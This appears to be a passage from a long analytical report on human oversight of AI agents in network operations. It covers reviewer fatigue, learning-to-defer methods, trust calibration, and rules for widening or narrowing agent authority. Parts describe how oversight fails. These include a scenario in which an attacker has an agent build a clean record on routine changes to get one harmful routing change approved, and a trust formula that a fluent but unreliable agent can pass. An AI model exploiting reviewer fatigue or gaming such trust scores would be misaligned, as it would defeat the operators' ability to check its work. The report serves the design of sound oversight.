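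An operator could instead rank the changes by risk, send only the riskier half to people and let the rest run without review. This is as safe as reviewing every change if the riskier half holds 66 ÷ 98, or about 68%, of the harmful changes. If it holds 80% of them, reviewers stop 79% of all harmful changes, up from 66% with the full queue. If it holds only 60%, they stop 59%, which is less than they would stop by reviewing every change.

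The full queue contains an average of 2.4 harmful changes a shift. When the four reviewers check all of it, 0.8 of these get through. If they check only the riskier half, which contains 80% of the harmful changes, about 0.5 get through. The operator avoids one harmful change every three or four shifts, but 240 changes a shift run without prior review.

The 68% doesn't depend on Turan's unrealistic assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect. If a fresh reviewer instead caught 84% and then declined in the same proportion, both averages would shrink by the same factor and their ratio would stay the same.

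The order of the changes matters more. Under Turan's formula, an extra review at the end of a session can't do harm, because even an exhausted reviewer catches 20% of problems. Extra reviews do harm only when they come before dangerous changes and leave the reviewer tired by the time those changes arrive. An auditor who has the whole day's changes could review them in order of risk, and adding more changes to the list would then never reduce the number of problems caught. An approver can't do this, because changes arrive throughout the shift and can't wait until the end. The argument against more review is therefore stronger for approval than for auditing.

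### Deciding who should judge a case

If reviews are limited, the operator must choose which actions to review. The simplest method is for a program to decide the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to a person. In 2018, David Madras, Toni Pitassi and Richard Zemel objected that this ignores how good the person is, since a case that confuses the program may also confuse the person. They proposed learning to defer, in which the program also learns when a person is likely to do better.

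The inputs are past cases, their correct answers and the person's answers. From these, the system trains a classifier, which answers cases, and a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the person should answer. The objective is to make as few mistakes as possible as a team, so the classifier's errors count only on the cases it keeps. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the best possible rule:

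send the case to a person if P(person is right) ≥ P(classifier is right)

If the classifier has an 80% chance of judging a firewall change correctly, the change should go to an engineer who judges 90% of such changes correctly. If the same engineer's accuracy is only 70% late in a shift, the classifier should decide instead. The standard method can't make this distinction because it assumes the engineer is equally reliable at all hours.

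Mou and colleagues measured how much this simplification reduces accuracy. They simulated three people whose accuracy drifted like that of three real annotators in an image-labelling project. With the standard method, the teams answered 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% of cases correctly. When the rejector could also learn how each person's accuracy changed over time, the figures rose to 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8%.

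### Budgeting for fatigue

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system that accounts for a reviewer's fatigue when deciding whether to send them a case. It bases each decision on the features of the case and the number of cases the person has already judged in the session. It is trained to get as many right answers as possible over a session of 100 or 200 cases while keeping the number sent to the person between two limits. During training, a penalty for deferring grows whenever the system exceeds the upper limit, and a penalty for not deferring grows whenever it falls below the lower one. Because each deferral tires the person slightly, the system can learn to handle an easy case itself so that the person is less tired for a hard one later.

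Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON with simulated experts whose accuracy rises briefly as they warm up, then falls along an S-shaped curve. In one image task, the experts' accuracy peaked at 80–100% and fell towards 40–50%. The researchers scored each method by averaging the team's accuracy over every division of the work, from the person handling every case to the person handling none. FALCON beat the best earlier method on four sets of images, by 0.9 to 3 percentage points.

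When each method could train on the fatigue pattern it would face, FALCON led by 0.8 points with experts who stayed sharp and by 5 points with experts who tired rapidly. An operator whose reviewers hardly tire would therefore gain little for the added complexity.

Zhang and colleagues also based one fatigue curve on a 1997 study of specialists reading breast X-rays, in which recall (the detection rate) fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again did better than the other methods, although the experts' answers were still simulated. The model also treats every case as equally tiring and allows no recovery within a session.

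### Budgeting for errors and capacity

FALCON treats all mistakes alike. This would be a serious flaw in the example network, where a system could be right almost every time by approving everything. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) introduces DeCCaF, a method that gives each kind of mistake its own penalty. Most of the researchers work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai.

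DeCCaF's inputs are the features of each case, the analysts' past decisions, the costs of a missed fraud and a false alarm, and the number of cases each analyst can handle. One model estimates how likely a case is to be fraudulent, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. A solver then assigns a whole batch at once to minimize the expected cost of mistakes without exceeding anyone's capacity. Without the limits, an analyst who was better than all the others would receive every case.

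Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on alerts about bank account applications, with teams of nine synthetic analysts. It reduced mistakes, weighted by severity, by 8.4% on average. They created six scenarios by varying the number of alerts and the relative weight of false alarms, and DeCCaF did significantly better than an earlier method in five of them. In the sixth, which had the fewest alerts and gave false alarms the least weight, it did no better than assigning cases at random.

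DeCCaF accounts for costs but treats capacity as a hard limit, so an analyst judges the last permitted case as accurately as the first. FALCON models fatigue but not costs. A network operator would need a model that includes both.

### Rationing alarms on a power grid

The closest parallel to network operations comes from power grids. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition in which software agents ran a simulated grid and had to ration their alarms to a human operator. An agent received the complete state of the grid every five minutes. It could then reroute power, change production, or warn the operator of trouble in one of three regions. An opposing program disconnected a line about once a day.

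The operator was represented only by an attention budget. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget recovered by 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of three. An agent with less than one unit couldn't send an alarm. An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, and 35 minutes was ideal because it would give the operator time to study the problem.

The cost of running the grid made up 70% of the score, and the quality of the alarms made up the rest. An agent earned 100 alarm points for avoiding a blackout and up to 100 for a well-timed warning before one. It lost 200 points if a blackout came without a valid warning.

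The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of 24 week-long scenarios. The winner gave valid warnings before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four. The winner sent fewer alarms, 0.63 a day compared with the runner-up's 0.78, and had too little budget to send another only 1.5% of the time, compared with 10% for the runner-up. In one scenario, the runner-up sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout, which was too early to count, and then ran out of budget.

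Marot and colleagues also tried a simple rule that sends an alarm if one line is disconnected and another is overloaded. The rule gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 scenarios when combined with an agent that took no action, but in only 10 with a skilled agent. The skilled agent could fix some of the overloads itself, so the alarms about them wasted attention. Adding a simulation of what would happen if further lines failed raised the figures to 21 with the inactive agent and 13 with the skilled one. An escalation rule that suits one agent may therefore be wasteful for a more capable one, and an operator that upgrades its agents should revisit the rule.

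Nobody received these alarms. The competition modeled attention as a budget that runs out, so it tested how agents cope with a limited budget but not how real operators respond to one.

### Hiring more reviewers

One objection to this argument is that the operator should hire more reviewers. With eight reviewers in the example network, each would judge 60 changes a shift, and together they would stop 98% of the harmful changes in the full queue. No way of halving the queue would be safer. The argument is therefore about how to use a fixed amount of attention, and is not a reason to refuse extra staff.

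But extra reviewers are expensive for what they catch. If the riskier half of changes contains 80% of the harmful ones, four more reviewers covering the other half would stop about one harmful change every two shifts, or one per 68 hours of work. An operator might gladly pay this to avoid an outage like AT&T's, but the cost grows with the number of agents, whose activity "compounds", as Reid and colleagues put it. Harmful changes would also still be rare, with each of the eight reviewers seeing one only about every three shifts.

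The operator could instead share the reviews among more of its existing engineers. If fatigue depends on how many reviews a person has done and wears off afterwards, eight people who each review for half a shift would do as well as eight full-time reviewers, without increasing the total hours of review.

### When the risk scores are poor

Halving the review queue helps only if the changes kept for review are riskier than the rest. In Turan's own results, the automated reviewer caught every dangerous action only by escalating almost every safe one too, and a stronger language model helped only slightly. Auto mode did even worse in Ji and colleagues' test, where its classifier blocked harmful actions no more often than harmless ones. Using such a classifier to pick which half to review would be no better than choosing at random. A random half would contain 50% of the harmful changes, and reviewing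 only that half would reduce the share of harmful changes that reviewers stop from 66% to 49%.

A useful score doesn't have to be very good, though. In signal detection terms, a sensitivity of about 0.46 is enough to put 68% of harmful changes in the riskier half, whereas the attentive reviewer in the earlier example had a sensitivity of 2. But the score has to reach 0.46 on the changes that the rules escalate, after most of the obviously safe ones have been filtered out. High accuracy on all 600 changes an hour may therefore be weak evidence of accuracy on these 60.

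Overall accuracy can also hide how much review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The system that needed less review was probably better at signalling which of its answers were wrong. In the example network, that difference in review would be 58 changes an hour, almost as many as the four reviewers now receive.

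Even a perfect risk score might not produce the best review queue. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should depend on how likely an output is to be wrong, whether a reviewer could do anything about it, how much damage it would cause and how much effort the review would take. If nobody can tell from a diff what a routing change will do at the evening peak, reviewing it may be a poor use of a reviewer's three minutes, even if the change is very risky. The change needs to be checked with a formal network model before a person reviews it.

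### How steep the real curve is

The most serious objection is that nobody knows how quickly people tire when they review agents' actions. Turan knows of no measured curve and suggests a human study. The answer matters a great deal, as this comparison for the example network shows:

| Fatigue curve | Mean detection rate, 120 changes | Mean detection rate, 60 changes | Harmful changes that the riskier half must hold |
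|---|---|---|---|
| Turan's formula, capacity 10 | 40% | 59% | 67% |
| Turan's formula, capacity 25 | 50% | 79% | 63% |
| Turan's formula, capacity 50 | 66% | 98% | 68% |
| Turan's formula, capacity 100 | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| Breast X-ray readers, with a steady decline | 71% | 74% | 95% |

The last row is the only one based on real people. It extends the decline that Zhang and colleagues took from the 1997 study. If network reviewers tire that slowly, halving the queue makes the network safer only when the risk score is almost perfect. Anthropic's testers seemed to decline much faster, though their early and late refusal rates came from different people. In an easy image task, Mou and colleagues found nine annotators who had passed attention checks but lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their sessions. People evidently decline at different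 rates, so a single curve for a whole team may be wrong for most of its members.

An operator could try to learn the curve from its own records. Mou and colleagues' system does this by tracking whether a person's recent answers were right. In a replay of the three annotators' real answers, it improved on the standard method by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Image labels have known answers, but a network operator may never find out that an approved change was harmful. It would have to plant harmful changes for reviewers to catch, which Mitchell and colleagues also recommend as direct evidence of whether a reviewer's judgement is getting worse.

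Such a test needs fewer planted changes when the curve is steep, which is also when the answer matters most. If the curve is as steep as Turan's with a capacity of 50, about 25 planted changes at each workload should be enough to detect the difference between 98% and 66%. If it is as gentle as the X-ray readers', the operator would need more than 2,000 at each workload. The operator could stop long before that, because a curve too gentle to detect in a few hundred tests is a weak reason to send people fewer changes.

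## Calibrated trust: matching reliance to reliability

Sending reviewers fewer changes saves some of their attention, but they still have to decide where to direct the rest. They cannot verify everything an agent did to produce a change, so each decision depends partly on trust. Reviewers approve an agent's mistakes when they trust it too much and spend time on changes that were already right when they trust it too little.

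### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean a feeling or an action. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) uses the word only for an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as approving a change without opening the evidence. Trustworthiness is what the agent can actually do.

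Reliance can change while trust stays the same. A reviewer who distrusts an agent may still approve its change unread because 30 more changes are waiting. Lee and See name workload, self-confidence and situational awareness as influences on reliance besides trust, so an operator can't infer trust directly from approvals.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used the term "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty didn't intervene when its automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

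According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers ignore how rare the real problem is. Suppose a program warns reviewers about 90% of harmful changes and 5% of harmless ones. If one change in 200 is harmful, about 11 of every 12 warnings are false, and reviewers will soon ignore them all.

Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate work without regard for how people will do the work that remains. An operator that adds agents until its reviewers can only skim has this problem, and adjusting the reviewers' trust won't solve it.

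### Right on average, wrong about both kinds

Trust calibration is how closely a person's reliance on a system matches its reliability on the task at hand. Trust can be well calibrated overall and still lack two other properties that Lee and See describe, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with the level of reliability. Specificity is how closely trust follows the reliability of one function of the system (functional specificity) or the system's reliability at a given moment (temporal specificity).

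Suppose the agents in the example network get 98% of routine port changes right, such as moving a customer to another socket on a switch, but only 80% of changes to routing policy, which determines what paths traffic may take. If a reviewer's 120 changes in a shift are 100 port changes and 20 routing-policy changes, the agents get about 114 of them right, or 95%. Most of the six wrong changes don't have the intended effect but do no harm, so these figures are consistent with one harmful change in 200.

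| | Port changes | Routing-policy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per shift | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong changes | 2 | 4 |
| Wrong changes that a reviewer with 95% trust in everything expects | 5 | 1 |
| Time per review if all get the same | 3 min | 3 min |
| Time per review with the best split | 2.4 min | 6.1 min |

A reviewer whose trust matches the average of 95% trusts port changes too little and routing-policy changes far too much. If all reviews are the same length, reviewers spend 150 minutes for each wrong port change and 15 minutes for each wrong routing-policy change. They should therefore spend more time on each routing-policy review and less on each port review.

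How much longer depends on what an extra minute achieves. Suppose each minute catches the same share of the problems that remain, and three minutes catch 84%, as with the attentive reviewer in the earlier example. Each minute then leaves 54% of the remaining problems uncaught, and the best split follows from:

extra minutes for the riskier kind = ln(ratio of error rates) ÷ ln(1 ÷ share left uncaught per minute)

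Routing-policy changes are wrong ten times as often, so their reviews should last almost four minutes longer. The reviewer then catches 91% of wrong changes instead of 84% in the same six hours of work. If a wrong routing policy also does more damage, the difference in review time should be even larger. But extra time helps only if the reviewer can use it for further checks, such as comparing the routes on neighbouring routers before and after the change.

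A reviewer who trusts port changes at 96% and routing policies at 94% has noticed which kind is riskier, but this trust has poor resolution because it differs by only two percentage points where reliability differs by 18. The reviewer's trust would have low temporal specificity if it still reflected the past month on a night when stale monitoring data made the agents less reliable for a few hours.

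Reviewers can partly judge an agent's reliability before they have experience with it. Lee and See group the grounds for trust into performance (what the system has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why it was built). An engineer who knows that an agent doesn't use traffic data can expect it to do worse on routing policies, even before seeing it make a mistake. For security operations, Mohsin and colleagues propose a separate trust threshold for each task, but they illustrate this only in a simulated environment.

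### How to measure trust

Researchers often simply ask people how much they trust a system, but people don't separate trust from related judgments as neatly as theorists do. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 British adults each rated 15 AI assessments of skin lesions on how much they trusted the assessment, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. Participants had difficulty telling the three apart.

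An operator that uses a questionnaire to choose sceptical reviewers could end up with reviewers who miss more failures. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a complacency scale caught 53.4% of the failures of a consistently reliable system, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

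Every approval gate provides acceptance and override rates with no extra work, but they are as ambiguous here as they were for Claude Code, because a high acceptance rate can mean that reviewers are well calibrated or that they aren't checking. On port changes, a reviewer with perfect judgement would refuse only two more requests per shift than one who approved everything without checking.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, resolve the ambiguity with two rates, calculated from cases where a person initially disagrees with the AI. Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that the person adopts, and under-reliance is the share of correct ones that they reject. Calculating either rate requires knowing the right answer, which a network operator often learns late or never.

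Measuring how much a reviewer checks doesn't require knowing the right answer. Logs can show whether the reviewer opened the evidence trace, how long they spent on it and whether they ran a query of their own, although opening a trace doesn't prove that they read it. A well-calibrated reviewer in the example should check routing policies more often than port changes. If the logs show no difference, the reviewer's trust probably lacks functional specificity.

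### Warning people when they rely too much

Adaptive trust calibration turns these measurements into a loop:

1. Estimate how reliable the agent is on this kind of task in present conditions.
2. Infer from the person's behaviour how much they trust it.
3. Check whether the two match.
4. If they don't, change what the interface shows, and watch whether the person's behaviour changes.

The estimate in step 1 takes a long time to become precise. Each agent in the example sends reviewers about ten changes a shift, but only one or two concern routing policy, so collecting 20 routing-policy changes takes about 12 shifts. Even then, if 16 of the 20 are right, the agent's true reliability could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The operator must also count verified outcomes rather than approvals. Otherwise, a reviewer who approves everything would give each agent a perfect record, and the loop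 would treat that reviewer's trust as deserved.

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, handle steps 2 and 3 by comparing the system with the person who uses it:

over-trust = the person thinks the system is better at the task than they are, but it is worse

A person over-trusts the system when they think it will do a task better than they would, but it does worse. Handing over the task presumably shows that they think this. Finding out whether they are wrong requires an estimate of how well the person and the system perform in practice. Under-trust is the reverse case, in which the person expects to do better than the system but does worse.

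In their online experiment, participants flew a simulated drone along a road and looked for potholes. At each checkpoint they could inspect a photograph themselves or leave it to the drone. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in a storm, while people were right more than 80% of the time in both. All participants could see a gauge of the drone's current reliability. Four of the five groups also received a cue when they over-relied on the drone at least twice within three checkpoints.

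| Cue | Manual inspections in good weather | Manual inspections in the storm | Sensitivity (d′) in the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 0.38 |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 0.52 |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 0.61 |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 0.92 |
| Cartoon drone with expressive eyes | 20% | 37% | 0.54 |

The group without cues hardly changed its behaviour when the storm began, despite the noise, the poor visibility and the gauge. The written message, "This choice might not be a good idea", worked best. It raised sensitivity by three-quarters of a standard deviation compared with no cue, and no other cue had a significant effect. Accuracy was also higher with the message, at 72% compared with 60%, but the accuracy differences between groups could have been due to chance.

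The experiment made the loop easier to run than it would be in a network. The researchers set the drone's reliability, so the detector didn't have to estimate it, and a drone that is wrong half the time makes many errors for warnings to catch. The analysis excluded 78 of the 194 participants because they strayed from the route and ran out of time. Still, the constantly visible gauge did little, which is a useful warning to anyone who plans to put a reliability score on the approval screen and leave it there.

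### Adjusting how much people see

Besides interrupting people with a cue, an interface can change how much information it gives them. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built a system that does this based on estimates of the user's trust and workload. In their simulation, a robot scouted buildings for gunmen and recommended light or heavy armour to the participant who had to search them. Searching in heavy armour took longer, but participants who met a gunman while wearing light armour lost 20 seconds. The robot was right 70% of the time.

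The robot's report had three levels of transparency, which set how much information it gave. The lowest showed only the finding and the recommendation, the next added a reading of the danger level, and the highest added seven thermal images that participants could judge for themselves. Akash and colleagues used data from 196 people to fit a model in which trust and workload are each either low or high. The system can't observe these states, so it updates their probabilities after each decision, using agreement with the robot as evidence of trust and response time as evidence of workload. It then chooses the level of transparency with the best expected balance of correct decisions and speed.

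Akash and colleagues tested three versions with 197 other people. Fixed high transparency produced the best decisions but slow responses. The adaptive versions fell between fixed low and fixed high transparency in both decision quality and speed, and giving more weight to correct decisions brought them closer to high transparency. The system therefore let designers trade accuracy for speed.

Srinivasan and Thomason instead adapted the kind of explanation people saw. Their participants solved 30 problems in a row, each first alone and then with an AI's recommendation and confidence score. After each problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Laypeople answered science questions in groups of 30, and doctors made diagnoses in groups of 20. Without intervention, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was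 lower.

When trust fell below 5, the AI gave reasons for its recommendation, and under-reliance dropped by 13–31%. When trust rose above 8, the AI gave reasons why it might be wrong, and over-reliance dropped by 10–23%. A ten-second pause before the final decision also reduced over-reliance when trust was high.

Most of these experiments used a simulated AI, but one used the language model Llama 3.1 to help laypeople with the science questions. When their trust was very low or very high, people answered 67.8% of the questions correctly with adaptive explanations and 58.4% without. When their trust was high, they adopted 42.4% of the model's wrong answers with adaptive explanations and 56.4% without. These gains are substantial, but their size is uncertain because each group had only 30 people.

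The fixed thresholds would cause trouble in a network. If agents get 98% of port changes right, trust of 9.8 out of 10 is appropriate, but it would trigger a list of doubts about every change, 100 times a shift. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be harmless when the AI is much more accurate than the person. Okamura and Yamada's comparison would be a better trigger because it responds to a mismatch rather than to high trust alone.

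### Whether explanations calibrate trust or only raise it

An explanation that calibrates trust widens the gap between how often people accept right and wrong recommendations, while one that only raises trust makes them accept more of both. In the Llama experiment, adaptive explanations widened this gap from 16.5 to 31.8 percentage points when trust was very low or very high, so they did more than make people generally more trusting or sceptical.

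Explanations worked less well when they were shown every time. Always showing supporting explanations made the doctors' diagnoses less accurate than showing none. Always showing counter-explanations had a similar effect on highly trusting laypeople when the AI was overconfident. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who get an explanation every time see many misleading ones and stop examining them closely.

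People also bring their own opinions to an explanation. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed participants pairs of answers from a system that combines document search with a language model. One answer in each pair was objectively better, but participants didn't always trust it more. Some overlooked or dismissed the explanations because they felt they already knew the topic. An experienced network engineer might do the same.

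Confidence scores can be calibrated without helping a reviewer find errors. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 90% of the changes marked "90%" turn out to be right. An agent that marked all 120 changes in the example "95%" would meet this standard but give the reviewer no help in finding the six wrong ones. A useful score also needs resolution, meaning that it separates the changes more likely to be right from those more likely to be wrong. According to *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026), current AI systems sound almost equally fluent whether or not they have good grounds, and their stated confidence is only weakly related to their reliability. An operator should therefore test the scores separately on each kind of change before showing them to reviewers.

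Telling people about a system's limits might work better than justifying each of its outputs. Ventura and colleagues gave each participant one of five introductions to the AI. One showed that rotating or blurring a photograph could change the AI's assessment of the same lesion. Only this introduction reliably affected calibration, and only in the ratings of individual cases. The set of 15 cases people saw explained far more of the variation than the introduction they received.

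Experience didn't improve calibration over the 15 cases either. That seems to contradict *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study in which people adjusted their trust in language models through repeated use. Feedback may explain the difference. The qualitative study describes people revising their trust after they act on it and evaluate the outcome, but Ventura and colleagues never told participants which assessments were right. Network reviewers often don't get this feedback either, so an operator that wants them to learn from experience needs to tell them how the changes they approved turned out.

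### When tiredness looks like trust

Adaptive interfaces infer trust from behaviour that fatigue also changes. In Akash and colleagues' model, a person with high trust agrees with the robot 97.9% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a person with low trust. A single agreement can therefore raise the estimated probability of high trust from 50% to 99.7%, which makes trust in this model nearly equivalent to agreement. The model also treats fast responses as a sign of low workload, so it would classify an exhausted reviewer who approves everything within a second as having high trust and low workload.

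This mistake can lead to the wrong remedy. The versions that gave most weight to correct decisions showed all seven images when trust was very high. That makes sense for someone who trusts the robot too much, but it gives a tired person more to read. Akash and colleagues also assumed that trust and workload don't affect each other, which they acknowledge may be false.

If a reviewer is about to approve a risky routing policy unread, the interface should interrupt them whether they are tired or overconfident. A short cue like Okamura and Yamada's can therefore be justified without identifying the cause, but a system that has to choose between offering more information and a break must identify it.

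The logs can help separate the two causes, since misplaced trust should reduce checking mainly for agents with a long clean record. The operator could also ask reviewers for a trust rating once an hour. Srinivasan and Thomason relied on ratings in their experiments. They also tried five methods of inferring trust from the interactions alone, but none had an F1 score above 0.5, where 1 means finding every moment of high or low trust without a false alarm.

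### Steering trust the wrong way

An interface meant to correct reviewers' trust can also mislead them. If an agent gets worse after a software update, a score based on last month's results will reassure reviewers when they should be checking more. The interface's effect on trust also depends on its designers' goals. Whenever Akash and colleagues' robot recommended heavy armour, one version of their system always tried to raise trust, because following that advice when it was wrong would waste only four seconds. A network operator that cares mostly about throughput could similarly tune its approval screen to raise trust.

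Attackers are another danger. Dykstra treats human supervisors' understanding as a target of attack in its own right, and notes that anyone who can influence an agent's inputs may be able to change how it interprets events. An attacker could let an agent build a spotless record on port changes, then use the resulting trust to get one harmful routing policy approved.

One reply is that every interface influences trust, even one that never adapts. A green tick beside "all checks passed" encourages approval every time it appears. The operator can make this influence safer by calculating reliability outside the agent, separately for each kind of change, and by giving reviewers access to the evidence at all times. Srinivasan and Thomason also recommend telling people that the system is modelling their trust. Yet one of their own interventions displayed "AI is thinking" for ten seconds while no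 extra reasoning took place, and it didn't reduce under-reliance.

A stricter safeguard is to let the interface prompt reviewers to check more but never less. A wrong estimate could then waste their time but couldn't lead them to skip a check. This safeguard adds to the workload. If routing-policy reviews in the example grow to 6.1 minutes while port reviews stay at three, the reviewers' utilisation rises from 75% to 88%, close to the level at which the queue starts to become unmanageable.

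## Changing an agent's authority as its record grows

A reviewer's trust in an agent affects how closely they check its changes. A separate rule determines which changes the agent may make without approval. In the network with 50 agents, this rule lets 540 changes an hour go ahead without a reviewer. Under adaptive authority, the rule expands or restricts what an agent may do without approval as the evidence about that agent changes.

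An agent's authority doesn't always match how much engineers trust it. An engineer may distrust an agent that has permission to retune every antenna, or trust one that still has to ask before changing a router. Excessive permission is harder to notice than excessive trust, because a reviewer who trusts an agent too much may still spot an odd line in a diff, but an overly permissive rule lets changes through without anyone reviewing them.

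Operators still have a good reason to want such rules, because if agents can never earn wider authority, the amount of review grows with the number of agents, however reliable the agents become.

### From a record to a permission

Several designs from 2026, for coding agents or for AI agents in general, contain parts of such a rule. Applied to a network, they combine into five steps:

1. Define the type of action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends widening authority for one class of action at a time, with a separate record for each. Moving a customer to another port and changing a routing policy would be two classes.
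2. Decide what counts as evidence. The record should include proposals that reviewers refused or the agent abandoned, because a list of executed changes leaves out the errors that someone stopped. According to *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), skill in analysis is not evidence of skill in execution, and results from a sandbox apply elsewhere only under conditions that the operator has defined. An agent that has diagnosed 1,000 faults correctly hasn't yet shown that it can repair one.
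3. Promote the agent when it meets a threshold set in advance. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent can't promote itself. It needs evidence of competence at the particular skill, and a person has to authorise the promotion on record. Raising a limit from five routers per change to 50 should count as a promotion too, since it lets through requests that the old limit would have stopped.
4. Demote the agent when its results get worse or its software changes. *The Digital Apprentice* does this automatically, without waiting for a person. A new model, prompt or surrounding program also reopens the question of how reliable the agent is. *Soei* (2026), a design for coding agents, demotes an agent if a model upgrade pushes one of its measurements past a threshold. A cool-down period before the next promotion stops the agent from moving up and down every few days.
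5. Set a ceiling. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes a fixed limit that no amount of good performance can raise, while the agent's authority varies below it. In a network, changes that nobody can undo belong above this limit. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly reserves standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse.

Demotion can overload the reviewers. Each agent in the example proposes 12 changes an hour, and reviewers normally see 1.2 of them. If an operator demotes two agents and sends all their changes to people, the load rises from 60 changes an hour to almost 82, but the four reviewers can complete only 80. An operator that demotes all 50 agents after a faulty model update would need 30 reviewers working without a break. The operator therefore has to slow or pause demoted agents as well, or the reviewers will start to skim when the agents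 are least reliable.

### The assurance contract

Bilal and colleagues give a more detailed account of what each level of authority should require. They attach an "assurance contract" to each rung of their autonomy ladder. It has five parts: the tools the agent may use, the evidence it must collect, the gates it can't bypass, the procedure for rollout, rollback and audit, and budgets for time, cost and risk. Tools and gates already define the rungs, so the other three parts are the contract's main addition:

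| Part of the contract | Planner–executor | Closed-loop controller |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Trace of queries and results, the diff, preconditions, a risk estimate, evidence for the rollback | Continuous trace, state of the monitors, the condition that triggered the action, evidence of recovery |
| Rollout and audit | Staged rollout, rollback plan, signed change record, a period of observation afterwards | Signed log of actions, record of rollbacks, scheduled audits of repeated actions |
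| Budgets and success | No violated invariants, quick rollback, limits on risk and time | Faster repairs with few regressions, no long-term drift from the intended state, limits on how often the agent acts |

An agent satisfies the contract on a job only if it meets every part. Suppose it restores the old routing weight and the packet loss stops, but it never ran the packet-counter query that the contract requires. That job doesn't count as a success when the agent is considered for promotion, because a lucky guess shouldn't earn it wider authority.

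The gate before a write action combines two strict checks with a risk limit. The change must comply with policy, pass verification of the network's invariants and stay below the maximum risk for that rung. Bilal and colleagues propose this score:

risk = α × blast radius + β × novelty + γ × (1 − test coverage)

Blast radius is how much of the network the change could affect, novelty is how far it departs from patterns known to be safe, and test coverage is how thoroughly the tests exercise the changed lines. The operator has to choose the weights and the limit.

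Bilal and colleagues offer the contract as a template and don't claim that every part of it has been validated. The contract specifies what an agent must do on each rung but not how long a record the agent needs to move up, so an operator would have to add that rule.

One of their worked examples shows what useful evidence might look like. An agent carries out 40 trial rollouts in a sandbox, 20 of which contain a planted fault. It rolls back 18 of the faulty ones and two of the healthy ones. The separate rollback rates of 90% for faulty rollouts and 10% for healthy ones are informative, whereas the overall rate of 50% is not, because an agent that tossed a coin could achieve it. Even so, with only 20 faulty rollouts, the agent's true rate of catching them could plausibly be as low as 68%.

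### A trust score that a failing agent can pass

Mohsin and colleagues do provide a formula that turns evidence into authority. In their 2025 framework for security operations centres, every quantity runs from 0 to 1:

trust = α₁ × explainability + α₂ × performance + α₃ × (1 − uncertainty)

autonomy = 1 − (λ₁ × complexity + λ₂ × risk) × (1 − trust)

human involvement = 1 − autonomy

The three weights in the trust score add up to 1. If they are equal, an agent with perfect explanations, no uncertainty and a performance of only 0.1 scores (1 + 0.1 + 1) ÷ 3, or 0.7. Its autonomy is also 0.7 if the task is as complex and risky as possible and the two λ weights are one half each. That is in the range for Level 3. So if performance means the share of tasks done correctly, an agent that fails at nine tasks out of ten would be allowed to carry out defined tasks alone and involve analysts only in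 exceptional cases.

The score can even rank this agent above a far better one:

| | Fluent but unreliable agent | Reliable but opaque agent |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 1 | 0.2 |
| Performance | 0.1 | 0.999 |
| Uncertainty | 0 | 0.2 |
| Trust score | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Human involvement in the hardest, riskiest task | 30% | 33% |
| Result with a minimum performance of 0.99 | No authority to act alone | The formula applies |

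A weighted sum lets an agent's strength in one respect make up for a failure in another. With a minimum for performance, explainability and certainty can still influence how much authority a competent agent gets, but they can't make up for poor performance.

Mohsin and colleagues evidently have such a check in mind, because they describe a new malware detector that only monitors until its accuracy has been confirmed. An operator could also measure uncertainty from the agent's errors instead of accepting the agent's own estimate, which would give the unreliable agent an uncertainty of 0.9 and a trust score of 0.4. But the formula requires neither precaution, so anyone who programs it as written will leave both out.

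The last equation is also doubtful because it assumes that people's involvement shrinks by exactly as much as the agent's autonomy grows. A closed-loop controller needs fewer approvals but more audits, so people's work may not shrink in proportion.

### What a clean record supports

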